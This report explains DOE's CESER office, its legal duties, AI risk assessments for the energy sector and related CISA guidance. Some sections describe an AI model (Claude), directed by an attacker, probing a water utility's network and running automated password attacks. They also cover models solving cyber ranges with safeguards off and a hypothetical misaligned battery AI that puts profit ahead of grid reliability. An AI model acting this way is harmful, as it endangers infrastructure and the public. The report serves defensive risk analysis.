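# The Department of Energy's CESER Office and Its Work with CISA on AI Risks to Energy Infrastructure

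## CESER's legal role in protecting the energy sector

The US Department of Energy's (DOE) Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) helps the owners of power grids, pipelines and refineries prepare for attacks, accidents and natural disasters. It now also works on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including AI used by attackers and AI that energy companies install in their own systems. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required an assessment of AI risks for each sector of critical infrastructure. DOE assessed the energy sector in coordination with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA combined the findings from all the sectors, and DHS published guidelines for infrastructure operators in April 2024.

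President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CESER's job rests on statutes from 2015 and 2021. What remains of the AI work therefore depends largely on what those statutes require and on whether warnings still reach the electric utilities that would have to act on them.

### Critical infrastructure and its lead agencies

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that losing them would do debilitating harm to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Most later policy uses that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The federal government sorts this infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, communications, financial services and health care. Each has a Sector Risk Management Agency (SRMA), the federal department that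 helps the sector manage its risks. DOE is the SRMA for energy, as the Treasury is for financial services.

CESER helps protect the energy sector, but it relies on the private companies that own much of the infrastructure. Federal plans work only if those companies choose to take part, pay for better security, and report breaches that may damage their reputations or bring legal trouble. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, which explains its budget request, states that every other sector needs energy to function.

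### How Congress gave DOE the job

DOE had the role before any statute assigned it. President Obama's 2013 Presidential Policy Directive 21 made DOE the "sector-specific agency" for energy, the older name for an SRMA. Congress put the cybersecurity part of the role into law in December 2015, in a highway bill called the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act. Section 61003 designated DOE the lead sector-specific agency for energy cybersecurity, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *Highway Bill Adds New Security Measures to Federal Power Act*. The section also added emergency powers over the grid to the Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity.

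Five years later, section 9002 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, set out a general list of duties for the agencies responsible for each sector. The GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the act expanded the agencies' existing responsibilities and added new ones. The act also changed their name from sector-specific agencies to sector risk management agencies (SRMAs). Under the U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*, the codified text of section 9002, any older legal reference to a sector-specific agency now means the SRMA for that sector, so DOE's 2015 designation carried over without a new vote.

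Congress also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the list of sectors and the choice of SRMAs at least every five years, and the President may then change either. The President probably has less room to make changes for energy than for most sectors, because DOE's cybersecurity designation is in a statute as well as a directive. GAO must also report every four years on how well the SRMAs do their work, and its next report is due around January 2027.

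Congress gave the role to DOE, which delegated it to CESER. The Secretary of Energy authorized the office to act for DOE as the sector-specific agency under the 2015 act, and the office also carries out the SRMA role under the 2021 act. CESER's strategic plan for fiscal 2026 to 2030, which the Department of Energy (2026) issued in February, lists both among the office's delegated powers, along with disaster response, defense production priorities and waivers of shipping rules in fuel emergencies.

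### The six duties

Section 665d of Title 6 of the U.S. Code sets out six responsibilities for every SRMA. CESER's own programs supply an example of each.

1. Support the management of risk. The agency runs programs that help owners and operators find and reduce threats and weaknesses, and it recommends security measures. CESER, for instance, funds cybersecurity technology and training at municipal and locally owned utilities.
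2. Assess risk. The agency identifies and ranks the sector's physical and cyber risks, and supports the national risk assessments that DHS leads. CESER produces a series called Analysis of Risk in the Energy Sector, which estimates what new threats could do to electricity, oil and gas supply.
3. Coordinate the sector. The agency is the day-to-day federal contact, and it chairs the council of government bodies concerned with the sector. CESER leads federal dealings with the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a body led by utility chief executives, and with its oil and gas counterpart.
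4. Help information move. The agency arranges for companies and government to exchange threat information, finds out what intelligence companies need, and keeps CISA's director aware of threats, in real time where possible. One CESER program places sensors in energy companies' systems to detect threats.
5. Support the response to incidents. The agency helps with restoration during and after an incident and, if CISA's director asks, with the national response to a cyberattack. After a hurricane, CESER leads the energy part of the federal disaster response.
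6. Prepare for emergencies. The agency works on joint plans and takes part in exercises. CESER sponsors two, Clear Path and Liberty Eclipse, whose scenarios draw on cyberattacks, physical attacks and supply problems.

Section 665d does not mention AI, but the second duty covers "cybersecurity threats, vulnerabilities, and consequences" in general, which includes attacks that use AI. DOE could therefore continue assessing AI risks to energy without an executive order. Executive Order 14110 added a deadline and a requirement for a separate report on AI, neither of which is in the statute.

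### Advice, emergency orders and mandatory standards

None of the six duties lets CESER tell a utility what to do. CESER can recommend that a utility test an AI tool before connecting it to a substation's controls, but a utility that ignores the recommendation does not violate section 665d.

The Federal Power Act lets DOE give orders in an emergency. Section 215A, described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Security provision within the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act (FAST Act)*, lets the Secretary order measures to protect or restore critical electric infrastructure. It applies once the President has identified in writing a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack, a physical attack or a severe solar storm. An order lapses after 15 days unless the President finds that the emergency continues. An older power, section 202(c), lets DOE order power plants to run and utilities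 to connect with one another when supply is at risk.

CESER has delegated authority under both sections, and its strategic plan includes an objective to standardize how it prepares such orders and gets them approved. DOE's recent use of section 202(c) has had little to do with cyberattacks. Utility Dive reported that the investment bank Jefferies expects DOE to keep using it to stop coal and gas plants from retiring. Both powers would be poorly suited to managing AI risk outside emergencies, because neither lets DOE set permanent rules for how utilities choose, test or supervise software.

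Permanent rules for electricity come from two other institutions, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created a system of mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the larger generators connected to it. NERC, a nonprofit, writes the standards. FERC, an independent regulator, approves them and can direct NERC to write one on a given subject. Both can impose penalties, which can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

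NERC's cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, require companies to control access to important systems, train their staff, manage software patches and report incidents. They don't cover pipelines, whose cybersecurity the Transportation Security Administration regulates, or most local distribution lines. CESER neither writes nor enforces any of these rules, although section 665d requires SRMAs to coordinate with independent regulators where appropriate. If CESER concludes that some use of AI endangers the grid, utilities have a standing obligation to act on that conclusion only if a regulator or Congress turns it into a rule.

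### CISA as national coordinator

A power failure stops water pumps and phone networks, and a phone outage slows the repair of power lines. No single SRMA can see all of these effects, so the government has a coordinator. Congress created CISA in 2018. On April 30, 2024, the Biden White House issued National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) to replace the 2013 directive. It made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordinating the whole effort through CISA's director, who serves as national coordinator. The memorandum also directs CISA to support SRMAs in their duties under the 2021 act, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. NSM-22 also gave more weight to minimum security requirements, on the view that voluntary measures have limits.

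Section 665d divides the work between CESER and CISA, and repeatedly uses the phrase "in coordination with the Director," meaning the director of CISA. CESER knows the energy industry and assesses energy risks, while CISA looks across sectors. DHS leads the national assessments, to which CESER contributes. In a cyberattack on a utility, CESER would deal with the consequences for power supply and keep in touch with the industry. CISA would lead the technical help to the victim and could call on CESER for support. CISA's director does not command DOE, though SRMAs are expected under the statute to act consistently with strategic guidance from the Secretary of Homeland Security.

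It is uncertain how much of NSM-22 still operates. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), which seeks to give state and local governments more responsibility for preparedness. The order gave the national security adviser 180 days to review all critical infrastructure policies and recommend which to revise, rescind or replace. DHS says implementation of NSM-22 paused for this review.

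The 180-day period ended in September 2025. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the policy documents the order called for were still not available. In late November, the White House announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), but it remains unclear whether the review has ended or whether NSM-22 has a successor.

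In March 2025, DHS ended the legal framework that had allowed companies and agencies to discuss infrastructure risks in confidence since 2006. After complaints from experts and infrastructure operators, it proposed a new one in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). CISA is rebuilding after staffing cuts, and its October strategy sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing what the agency can do (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). DOE's duties under section 665d still apply, because pausing a memorandum does not suspend a statute, but most of those duties depend on a working partner at CISA.

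### Budget, staff and leadership

CESER is a small office for its assignment. Congress gave it $200 million in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. DOE requested $150 million for 2026 and has requested $160 million for 2027. HSToday's *DOE Allocates $160M to Secure Energy Systems* gives the same 2027 figure, which MeriTalk put at 16% below the 2026 level. This implies that CESER received about $190 million for 2026, about $40 million more than DOE requested.

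The part of the budget that pays for SRMA work in the narrow sense is much smaller. The 2026 request included $11 million for SRMA planning, preparedness, risk analysis and risk management, compared with $74 million for developing security tools and technologies. Program direction, the budget line that covers federal salaries and overhead, is the best guide to staffing. It was $28 million in fiscal 2025, and DOE proposed cutting it to $23 million.

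MeriTalk reported that the 2027 budget proposal would move CESER's research money away from traditional cybersecurity and toward AI. But the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows CESER's AI spending falling from $33.5 million in 2025 to $25.5 million in 2026 and a requested $17.8 million in 2027. That would reduce AI from about 17% of the office's budget to 11%. A new budget structure for 2027 may explain some of the difference. Much of CESER's AI work falls under a program called AI-FORTS, which aims to protect energy systems from AI-enabled attacks, use AI to defend them, and secure the AI that energy companies run.

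CESER has also had three leaders in 2026. Alex Fitzsimmons, who signed the strategic plan in February, left around the end of May to become acting under secretary of energy, as Bennet (2026) reported in *DOE Names Andrew McClure to Lead CESER*. Emily Burdick, the principal deputy director, ran the office in the interim. DOE named Andrew McClure director on July 29 in *CESER Appoints Director Committed to Strengthening and Securing the U.S. Energy Sector* (2026). McClure spent nine years at Forgepoint Capital, a venture firm that invests in cybersecurity companies. Before that, he directed signals intelligence and cyber teams as a Marine Corps intelligence officer.

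## The Department of Energy's assessment of AI risks to energy

Section 4.3(a)(i) of Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) required the head of each SRMA, and of each agency that regulates critical infrastructure, to assess the risks of AI in its sector and send the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The first assessment was due within 90 days of the order, a deadline GAO gave as January 29, 2024. After that, agencies had to report at least once a year.

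The order, available on GovInfo, required agencies to examine how deploying AI might expose infrastructure to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and to consider ways to reduce those weaknesses. They coordinated with CISA's director "for consideration of cross-sector risks," the same division of work as in section 665d. The order only encouraged independent regulators to contribute, so FERC, which approves the grid's mandatory standards, could decline.

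The section doesn't mention attackers who use AI, but its phrase "potential risks related to the use of AI" is broad enough to cover them, and CESER included them in its assessment.

### The interim assessment

CESER produced an interim assessment with support from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory in California, and consulted energy companies and other partners in the sector. Only a summary, dated April 26, 2024, is public. DOE released it three days later with the announcement *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024).

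The summary covers ten broad sets of AI applications. DOE now says the sector relies on AI to plan, operate, monitor and defend energy systems, and the ten sets fit roughly into those four activities. A utility might use AI to forecast demand, schedule a battery, spot a transformer that is about to fail, or look for intruders in its network. CESER expected large benefits for security, reliability and resilience, but concluded that companies would need regularly updated guidance to get them safely.

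CESER sorted the risks into four categories, one more than CISA's template for the sector assessments. The examples here are illustrations.

- **Unintentional failures.** An AI system makes a damaging mistake without any attacker. A forecasting model might underestimate demand on an unusually cold night, leaving the grid operator with too few power plants ready to run.
- **Attacks on AI.** Someone manipulates an AI system that an energy company uses, or extracts private information from it. False sensor readings could persuade a monitoring model that an overheating transformer is healthy.
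- **Hostile uses of AI.** Attackers use AI of their own, for instance to write malicious software or find a way into a utility's control systems.
- **Compromised software supply chains.** An attacker tampers with a model, a data set or a piece of code before the utility installs it. One corrupted component in a popular forecasting product could reach many utilities at once.

The categories overlap in practice. For example, a tampered component may cause an error that looks like an ordinary failure. The categories are still useful because they call for different defenses. Testing a model against unusual weather does little to stop an attacker who has changed its code.

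### Bias, extrapolation and misalignment

CESER's summary distinguishes three sources of unintentional failure. One is bias, a systematic error that a model often acquires from unrepresentative data. For example, a forecasting model trained mostly on data from cities might keep misjudging demand in rural areas.

Extrapolation means applying a model to conditions outside the data it learned from. The summary gives the example of an AI system that decides when to charge and discharge energy storage during extreme weather. Suppose the system learned from ordinary winters, when demand peaked in the evening and then fell. In a freeze that lasted several days, it might empty the batteries on the first evening and have nothing left for the next morning. The utility would have had little warning of this from the system's performance in normal weather.

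Misalignment occurs when a system pursues a different goal from the one its operators or the public want it to pursue. CESER's example is a system that puts profit before reliability. A battery owner earns money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. An AI system told only to maximize that income might sell stored energy that the grid would need in an emergency an hour later.

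More data can reduce bias and extrapolation, but it could make a misaligned system worse, because the system would get better at pursuing the wrong goal. The remedy for misalignment is to change the goal or set limits that the system can't cross, such as a minimum battery charge.

### Autonomous control and human supervision

CESER judged in 2024 that AI was unlikely to gain autonomous control of critical energy systems soon, and that human supervision lowers most of the risks. For example, an operator who has to approve each battery schedule can reject a bad recommendation before it could cause a blackout.

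The prediction about autonomy seems to have held so far, but research is moving toward more autonomy, some of it with CESER funding. *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, published in August 2026 by Sandia National Laboratories, another DOE laboratory, describes four projects that CESER funds. One of them, CyPhyAI, would analyze network data and physical measurements from the grid, choose a response to an attack, and carry it out or recommend it to an operator. Saman Zonouz, who leads a Georgia Tech laboratory that studies power system security, also expects that some AI systems may become able to change grid operations, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). Neither source describes a utility that has already handed control to AI.

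Sandia's argument for CyPhyAI is that defenders will need to react faster to attackers who use AI. This need for speed is also the main difficulty with relying on human supervision. An operator who has a day to review a battery schedule can question it, but one with seconds to respond to an attack may have to accept what the software proposes or let it act alone.

Supervision also works only if people can recognize a bad recommendation. CALYPSO, another of the Sandia projects, helps by giving operators explanations and confidence measures along with the AI's findings, and keeps a person involved in the decision. Zonouz prefers to plan for failure, with a grid that keeps running safely even when an AI system breaks down or an attacker takes it over. This is a safer basis for policy than CESER's 2024 judgment because it doesn't depend on a person catching every error.

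For hostile uses of AI, supervision gives little protection. A utility can supervise its own software, but it has no say over an attacker's.

### Hostile use since 2024

*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes an early real-world example. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organizations with the help of two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it.

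Claude found a server that linked the office network to operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. It identified the server as important without being told to look for industrial systems. It then consulted the vendor's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them in a large automated attack. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational technology.

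Dragos, which examined more than 350 files from the case, concluded that the AI's contribution was to speed up familiar techniques. Claude wrote and repeatedly improved a 17,000-line program for use inside the network. It also identified the industrial link within hours, although the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. Dragos added that it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models offered no new capabilities specific to industrial control.

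Newer models have since done much better in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network in which researchers can safely test attacks. Despite its name, it represents a company's office network, not a power grid. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not deliberately leave a way in.

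| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

These figures come from Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior that AISI had not previously seen in its ranges.

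The test conditions favored the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary users could do with the public versions, as AISI noted in the technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). No defenders were at work during the tests, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real utility with an alert security team would be harder to break into.

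Even so, the result matters for energy. The attacker in Mexico went through the office network to look for industrial equipment, and a capable model could make that first stage easy even at a company with good security. Zero Energy did not test the second stage, which is getting into the controls and doing physical damage. An older AISI range called Cooling Tower comes closer to testing it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* described the range as a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenses, and the models started with access to the network.

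CESER was therefore right to include hostile uses of AI in its 2024 assessment. Dragos's reassurance about industrial capabilities is based on models from early 2026. The Zero Energy results make it a less reliable guide to what attackers could do next, though they don't show that AI can black out a defended grid.

### The follow-up promised for 2024

CESER presented its first assessment as a start. In April 2024 it promised three pieces of further work:

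- listening sessions on AI with energy companies and technical experts that summer
- a review, with the industry, of publicly available energy data and of whether AI tools could make it more useful to attackers
- an updated assessment by the end of the year

The review of public data addressed the concern that AI could make it easier to find a power system's weakest points by combining maps, regulatory filings and equipment details that may each seem harmless on their own.

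CESER does not appear to have published the update, the results of the data review or any record of the sessions. It may have done some of this work privately, because companies are often reluctant to discuss their weaknesses in public. The second yearly assessment under EO 14110 was due in January 2025, the month President Trump revoked the order. The revocation ended the yearly requirement but does not explain why the update CESER had promised for 2024 did not appear.

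The pace of AI progress makes the gap more serious. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold between yearly assessments. AISI based the estimate on a narrow set of tests and warned against treating it as a forecast, though two later models exceeded the trend. The only public version of DOE's assessment is now more than two and a half years old.

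### AI-FORTS and the Mjölnir testbed

CESER has continued the technical work through AI-FORTS (Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems), which DOE now presents as part of President Trump's AI policy. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* calls the program's three aims "secure from AI," "secure with AI" and "secure AI." Defending against AI-enabled attacks includes developing tests that anticipate them, and AI can be used defensively to detect intruders and help staff respond to an incident.

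The aims cover CESER's 2024 categories of hostile uses of AI and attacks on AI. None mentions the software supply chain, although work on securing AI could include it.

In April 2026, CESER and Lawrence Livermore launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. Users upload a model and choose which attacks to run against it. A test of a model that forecasts demand, for example, might alter a few temperature readings and measure how much the forecast changes. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results indicate how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs after a failure or compromise.

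Mjölnir quantifies these weaknesses, so a utility choosing between two products can see which is more robust and by how much. Utilities, grid operators, vendors and researchers can use it. It is more practical than a list of risk categories, but DOE has not published test results. A robust model can also still cause harm if a utility gives it the wrong goal or too much control.

In July CESER and the laboratory added Stormbreaker, which tests large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same fixed problems, but Stormbreaker can also vary the instructions, tools or simulated environment to see which change affects the result. It can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic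 AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that operators can use Stormbreaker to study attacks as well as defense. It could therefore help show how well the newest models can attack power equipment, a question Zero Energy leaves open. DOE has not published results from Stormbreaker either.

CESER also funds testing and defense work elsewhere. Sandia's STAISYS project will build simulated energy systems that contain AI, attack them, and estimate the damage and the uncertainty in the results. NLR, the DOE laboratory formerly named the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, supports a CESER project on AI that detects and counters attacks on groups of small power sources such as solar installations. NLR researchers attack the project's AI models to find their weak points.

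A Sandia project called Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2) uses large language models to process grid data and find the source of an attack. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) reports that it detects and locates threats with 95% accuracy and cuts data preparation from two months to a few hours.

The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a system checks 10,000 events, of which 10 are attacks, and correctly identifies 95% of the attacks and 95% of the harmless events. It would catch nine or ten attacks but raise about 500 false alarms, so roughly 98% of its warnings would be wrong. C2E2 may do much better, but DOE's announcement doesn't include the numbers needed to tell.

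Sandia plans to study hallucinations next, in which the AI produces false information. In C2E2, a hallucination could hide a real attack or falsely indicate one. A related Sandia project, GANDALF, will develop ways to measure how often hallucinations occur.

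## CISA's cross-sector analysis and the DHS guidelines for operators

DOE was one of nine SRMAs that had to report on AI risks by January 29, 2024. CISA had to get comparable reports from all nine, combine them, and turn the result into advice that a hospital or a power company could use.

### From template to guidelines

CISA began its work on November 6, 2023, a week after President Biden signed EO 14110. Its National Risk Management Center, which identifies major risks to infrastructure, held a workshop that day with officials from the SRMAs. CISA then gave the agencies a list of AI risk categories with possible remedies, and a template with sections for a sector's methods, its uses of AI, the risks, and ways to reduce them.

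GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the assessments, dates the template to November in some places and December in others. If December is right, the agencies had at most about eight weeks left when they received it, including the holidays.

Seventeen of 18 sector coordinating councils, the industry bodies that represent companies in each sector, told GAO that their sector risk management agency (SRMA) had asked for their views on AI risks. Mitchell (2024) reported in *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments* that CISA consulted companies in the sectors it leads and thanked them for responding on "quick timelines."

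The nine SRMAs sent DHS 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and a separate one for election infrastructure. CISA analyzed them together and led the drafting of the guidelines, *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Risk*. DHS (2024) announced the guidelines on April 29, 2024, the same day DOE released its own summary.

### Three categories of risk

CISA's analysis sorted AI risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The DHS guidelines kept these categories. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists examples including automated physical attacks, interruptions to an AI system's service, and relying on a system too much or too little.

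Three of CESER's four categories have a direct equivalent in this scheme.

| CESER's category | CISA's category |
|---|---|
| Hostile uses of AI | Attacks using AI |
| Attacks on AI | Attacks targeting AI systems |
| Unintentional failures | Failures in AI design and implementation |
| Compromised software supply chains | Any of the three, depending on the cause |

Supply chain risks fall under more than one category. Hogan Lovells lists supply chain vulnerabilities under design failures, but puts supply chain compromises carried out with AI under attacks using AI. Corrupting a forecasting model before a utility buys it is also an attack on an AI system. CESER's separate category for supply chain risks is probably more useful to a utility, because utilities defend against corrupted products mainly during purchasing, by choosing vendors, writing contracts and checking software on delivery.

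### What the sectors use AI for

The SRMAs identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. CISA grouped them into ten types:

- operational awareness, meaning a clearer picture of what an organization's systems are doing
- performance optimization
- automation of routine operations
- event detection
- forecasting
- research and development
- systems planning
- customer service automation
- modeling and simulation
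- physical security

Most of these uses involved predictive AI, which makes estimates from past data. Companies had mainly added AI to work that was already partly automated. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the SRMAs reported less adoption where results were more uncertain or the logic more complex, as in forecasting, optimization and simulation. They expected the more complex uses to come later.

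That pattern may not fit electricity well. Utilities have to forecast demand every day, and scheduling batteries is an optimization problem. An average across 16 sectors could therefore understate how central AI is to a power company's operations. DHS recognized the general problem and told operators to consider their own sector and circumstances when choosing safeguards.

### Govern, map, measure, manage

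The DHS guidelines follow the structure of the AI Risk Management Framework, which divides AI risk management into four functions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published this voluntary framework in January 2023.

In this invented example, a utility uses an AI model to decide when a large battery charges and discharges, and a winter storm is coming.

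1. **Govern** means deciding who is responsible and making safety a priority for the whole organization. The utility puts its head of grid operations in charge of the model. It also lets any operator on shift switch the model off without asking the traders who profit from the battery.
2. **Map** means understanding how a particular system is used and what could go wrong. The utility notes that the battery supports a substation serving a hospital, and that the model learned from five mild winters. Staff list two dangers for a storm: the model could empty the battery too early, or someone could feed it a false weather forecast.
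3. **Measure** means testing and tracking those risks. Engineers run the model on 50 ordinary winter nights and 10 simulated storms. The battery never falls below 30% charge on the ordinary nights, but does so before dawn in four of the storms. They also alter the temperature data to see how easily a false forecast changes the schedule.
4. **Manage** means acting on the results, starting with the most serious. Whenever a storm warning is in force, the utility sets a minimum charge of 40% that the model can't override, and an operator approves each schedule. If actual demand differs from the forecast by more than 10%, the battery switches to a fixed schedule that doesn't use AI.

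After the storm, the utility would compare what happened with its test results and repeat the process, since DHS describes risk management as continuous throughout a system's life.

NIST's framework lets each company decide what failure rate is acceptable, so another utility could see the same four failures in ten storms and change nothing. This flexibility is reasonable for a document that has to suit both banks and dams, but two companies can follow the guidelines and end up with very different levels of safety.

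### The plan to make the guidelines mandatory

The guidelines were voluntary, but EO 14110 set out a process that could make part of them binding. Section 4.3(a)(iv) (Federal Register, 2023) gave the national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate federal agencies' efforts to "take steps for the Federal Government to mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof."

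The deadline, counted from the document's date of April 26, was December 22, 2024, about four weeks before President Biden left office. No mandate for electric utilities appears to have resulted.

Even with a determined effort, making the guidelines mandatory for the grid would have been slow. The order only encouraged independent regulators such as FERC to consider mandates, and NERC would probably have had to write a new standard first.

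### GAO's audit

In December 2024, GAO published its audit of the 17 assessments behind the guidelines. GAO measured them against six criteria it drew from federal guidance on risk assessment, and none met all six.

| Criterion | Fully met | Other assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
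| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | All 17 fell short |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those remedies to risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

To identify a risk fully, an agency's assessment had to cover the threat, the weakness it exploits, the potential damage and the likelihood. Most assessments covered the first three, but only one gave a likelihood, and none combined likelihood and damage into a level of risk. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable but didn't say what they were.

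GAO did not say which results belonged to which sector, because the assessments may contain sensitive information. All 17 assessments, including DOE's, identified uses of AI, but none fully identified the risks, evaluated their level or matched remedies to them. DOE's assessment probably documented its method and proposed remedies, as nearly all the others did, and it probably did not include estimates of how likely the risks were.

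### Why likelihood matters

An agency can't rank risks by damage alone. For example, a power company could face a regional blackout if an attacker corrupts a widely used forecasting product, or a local outage if a battery scheduling model makes a mistake in a storm.

| Hazard | Damage | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted forecasting product, low estimate | $500 million | 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 |
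| Corrupted forecasting product, high estimate | $500 million | 1 in 100 | $5 million |
| Battery scheduling mistake | $5 million | 1 in 5 | $1 million |

The blackout would do 100 times as much damage as the scheduling mistake. But at the low estimate of the chance of corruption, the scheduling mistake costs twice as much in an average year, so a company with $600,000 a year to spend on preventing one of the two should prevent the scheduling mistake first. At the high estimate, preventing the corrupted product comes first by a wide margin. The priority changes when the chance of corruption passes 1 in 500. Most of the 17 assessments probably would have listed both hazards and described their damage, but that isn't enough to determine whether a company's chance of corruption is above or below 1 in 500.

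A regulator might reasonably give a regional blackout more weight than its expected loss alone would justify, because people could die in it. The regulator would still need to know whether to expect one every century or every thousand years.

The agencies reasonably argued to GAO that 90 days was too short, that uses of AI were changing quickly, and that they had little data on the risks. CISA officials agreed that historical data was limited and might remain so. Nobody in January 2024 had a record of AI-related blackouts from which to calculate a rate, and a precise figure without supporting data could have been worse than none. But a rough range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100," would have shown where the ranking was uncertain and what the government most needed to find out.

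CISA was also partly to blame. In its 2023 template, it did not ask SRMAs to estimate likelihood, evaluate the level of risk or match remedies to risks. Most SRMAs said they had followed the template, but an agency that filled it in correctly would still have failed half of the audit's criteria.

GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly fix its guidance and template and share the changes with every SRMA. DHS agreed and promised new guidance by March 31, 2025, two months after the next assessments were due at the end of January. DOE sent only technical comments on the audit.

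### The second round

CISA had already begun to improve the process. It briefed the SRMAs in May 2024, held two workshops in July and issued a new template in August. CISA now asked agencies to define specific threats and consequences, link remedies to particular uses of AI, and quantify risks, such as with percentages or rankings. GAO judged that the template fixed most of the problems but didn't fully address likelihood. A separate DHS framework from November 2024, on the roles of AI developers, infrastructure operators and others, covered the level of impact but not likelihood.

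President Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than two weeks before the second round was due. It is unclear whether DOE or any other agency delivered its assessment.

Three days after the revocation, the president signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Federal Register (2025). It directed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under EO 14110. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, anything that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The order did not itself withdraw the DHS guidelines. A utility can keep using them because voluntary advice does not depend on an executive order, and the NIST framework is older than EO 14110.

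The recommendation to fix the template is still open. In July 2026, GAO listed a new target date of March 31, 2027, two years after the original one. DHS attributes the delay to the pause of NSM-22, the 2024 memorandum on infrastructure protection. It says no sector risk assessments can go ahead until the White House finishes reviewing the memorandum, and that CISA will then return to the subject with the SRMAs "as appropriate."

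This explanation is weak. The requirement for AI assessments came from EO 14110, not NSM-22, and SRMAs still have a statutory duty to assess risks. CISA could also correct a template without waiting for anyone to fill it in. DHS may see little point in updating a form for assessments that the White House no longer requires. That would be understandable, but the new target date would then depend on a decision outside DHS.

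### CISA's 2025 guidance on industrial systems

CISA has continued to publish advice on AI. The most relevant to energy is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with Australia's cybersecurity agency. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from five other countries also took part. It has four principles:

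- understand AI and its particular risks
- consider whether there is a good case for using it in operational technology at all
- set up governance and testing
- build in human oversight and ways to fail safely

NSA (2025) put the second principle more bluntly in its announcement, advising operators to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

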